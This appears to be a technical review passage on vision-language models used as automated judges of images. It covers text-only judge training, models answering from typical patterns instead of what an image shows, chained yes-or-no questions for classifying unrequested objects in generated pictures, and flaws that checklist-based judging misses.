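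Training a vision-language judge on text alone can bring its scores on image tasks closer to people's. In *FLEX-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model on about 1,000 written examples of how to evaluate text. Across 14 kinds of task involving images, the correlation between its scores and people's rose from 0.17 to 0.33. A rival trained on 113,000 examples with images reached 0.31, and GPT-4V, a much larger model, reached 0.42. Perhaps the model could already see the relevant details in the images and learned to weigh them better. It may also have become better at telling good prose from bad, which would be enough to score well if the benchmark's better answers are also better written. Testing the judge with the wrong images would help to distinguish these explanations. Training on more text, however, made the judge worse at multimodal tasks.

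### Seeing what ought to be there

Generated images are a hard test of whether a judge uses what it is shown, because they often contain things that are unusual in real life. Hands nearly always have five fingers, so a model that relies on this pattern will report five even when the picture shows six.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about nearly 10,000 generated images and over 3,000 real ones. They tested 23 models on a random fifth of the benchmark. Annotators wrote the answers for most questions, and at least three other people checked each of those answers. The table compares the best of five human experts with the two best models overall.

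| What the questions covered | Best expert | Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the image | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| Visual quality | 66% | 60% | 75% |
| Whether it is real or plausible | 73% | 84% | 77% |
| Safety and fairness | 90% | 93% | 93% |

Gemini-3-Pro ranked first of the 23 models on content and authenticity but 17th on quality. A developer who chose an assistant by its overall score could get a poor judge of blur, composition and distorted shapes. Most of the models were right only about 60% of the time overall.

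For each question, Zhao and colleagues recorded both what the image showed and what its prompt specified. The models never saw the prompts. On average, the models were 10.4 percentage points less accurate when the image departed from its prompt, and 88.6% of their mistakes on those images matched the prompt. Prompts usually describe ordinary things, so a model that answers with what is typical instead of what the image shows will often match the prompt by accident.

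The 88.6% is weaker evidence than it looks. About two thirds of the benchmark's questions have only two options, so when the image and the prompt support different answers, the only wrong answer is the one that matches the prompt. If the mistakes came from the same mix of questions, and the remaining questions had four options, random mistakes would match the prompt about 79% of the time. The drop in accuracy is better evidence, although Zhao and colleagues point out that images that depart from their prompts may be harder to judge.

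Training can reduce some of these weaknesses. After a small model called Ovis2.5-9B was trained on four fifths of the benchmark, its score for telling real images from generated ones in the remaining fifth rose from 56% to 93%. But the researchers split the items at random, so the training and test images came from the same generators, and the model may have learned to recognise those generators. The earlier experiments with deepfake and speech detectors suggest that it could do much worse on images from a new generator.

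### One broad question or several narrow ones

More specific questions helped people agree about artifacts and text in images, and they seem to help model judges too. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied image generators that draw things a prompt mentions but doesn't ask for. Given the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", a generator may give the coach a tiger's head, which ruins the picture, or put a tiger on the team's banner, which is harmless but uncalled for. Leaving the tiger out is correct, and so is working it into a stylised poster.

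Claude Opus 5 sorted images into these four outcomes. When the researchers asked it to choose one of the four directly, its agreement with people was only 0.46 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. They then replaced the single question with a chain of yes-or-no questions, each asked separately:

1. Does the tiger appear in the image? If it doesn't, and the rest of the picture fits the prompt, the generator correctly left it out.
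2. If it does appear, is it there in a way the prompt calls for? If so, and the picture fits the prompt, this is the stylised poster.
3. If not, does the tiger break the picture? The answer separates the tiger's head from the banner.

With the chain, agreement was 0.61 on the images the researchers used for development. The model then traced each of its mistakes to the question that caused it and proposed new wording, which raised agreement to 0.68. On test images, agreement was 0.58. The researchers don't say which images produced the 0.46 or report refining the direct question in the same way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Most of the test images also shared a prompt with a development image. On the 148 that didn't, agreement was 0.54.

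| Decision on the test images | Model and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the object appears | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Whether the generator made this mistake | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Which of the four outcomes it is | 0.58 | 0.70 |

This comparison favors the model because the researchers tested it on images whose human labels agreed, while the figures for two people include images on which they had disagreed. The model was also much weaker than people when a prompt described something hidden from view, such as words on the far side of a whiteboard. On those images, its agreement with people across the four outcomes was 0.41, compared with 0.75 between two people.

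The model is nearly as reliable as a person at noticing whether a tiger is in the picture, but much less reliable at judging whether the tiger belongs there. An assistant could therefore report the tiger on the banner and let the evaluator decide whether it belongs. The evaluator could also check the report at a glance. Huang and colleagues used the chain only to replace human labelling, so nobody has tested this division of work.

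Older automatic measures do badly on this task because they score a picture higher for containing whatever the prompt mentions. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of images that the same generator had made from the same prompt, one with the mistake and one without. The faulty image scored higher in 64% to 66% of pairs on CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image matches a text, and on two measures of human preference. Claude Opus 5's ratings favoured the correct image in 88% of pairs. But Claude Opus 5 had also labelled which images were correct, so that figure partly measures its agreement with its own labels.

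Narrow questions also catch only the flaws that somebody thought to ask about. *Modality Maturity Index* looked at a small sample of outputs that the judge had passed and people had rejected. In most of them, the model had been asked to edit or adapt a picture or video, and the result had strayed from the original. The judge had the original but marked one checklist item at a time. One prompt in the benchmark asks a model to remove the people from a photograph, turn it into a painting and make the sky pink. A judge could tick off all three even if the painting showed a different place.
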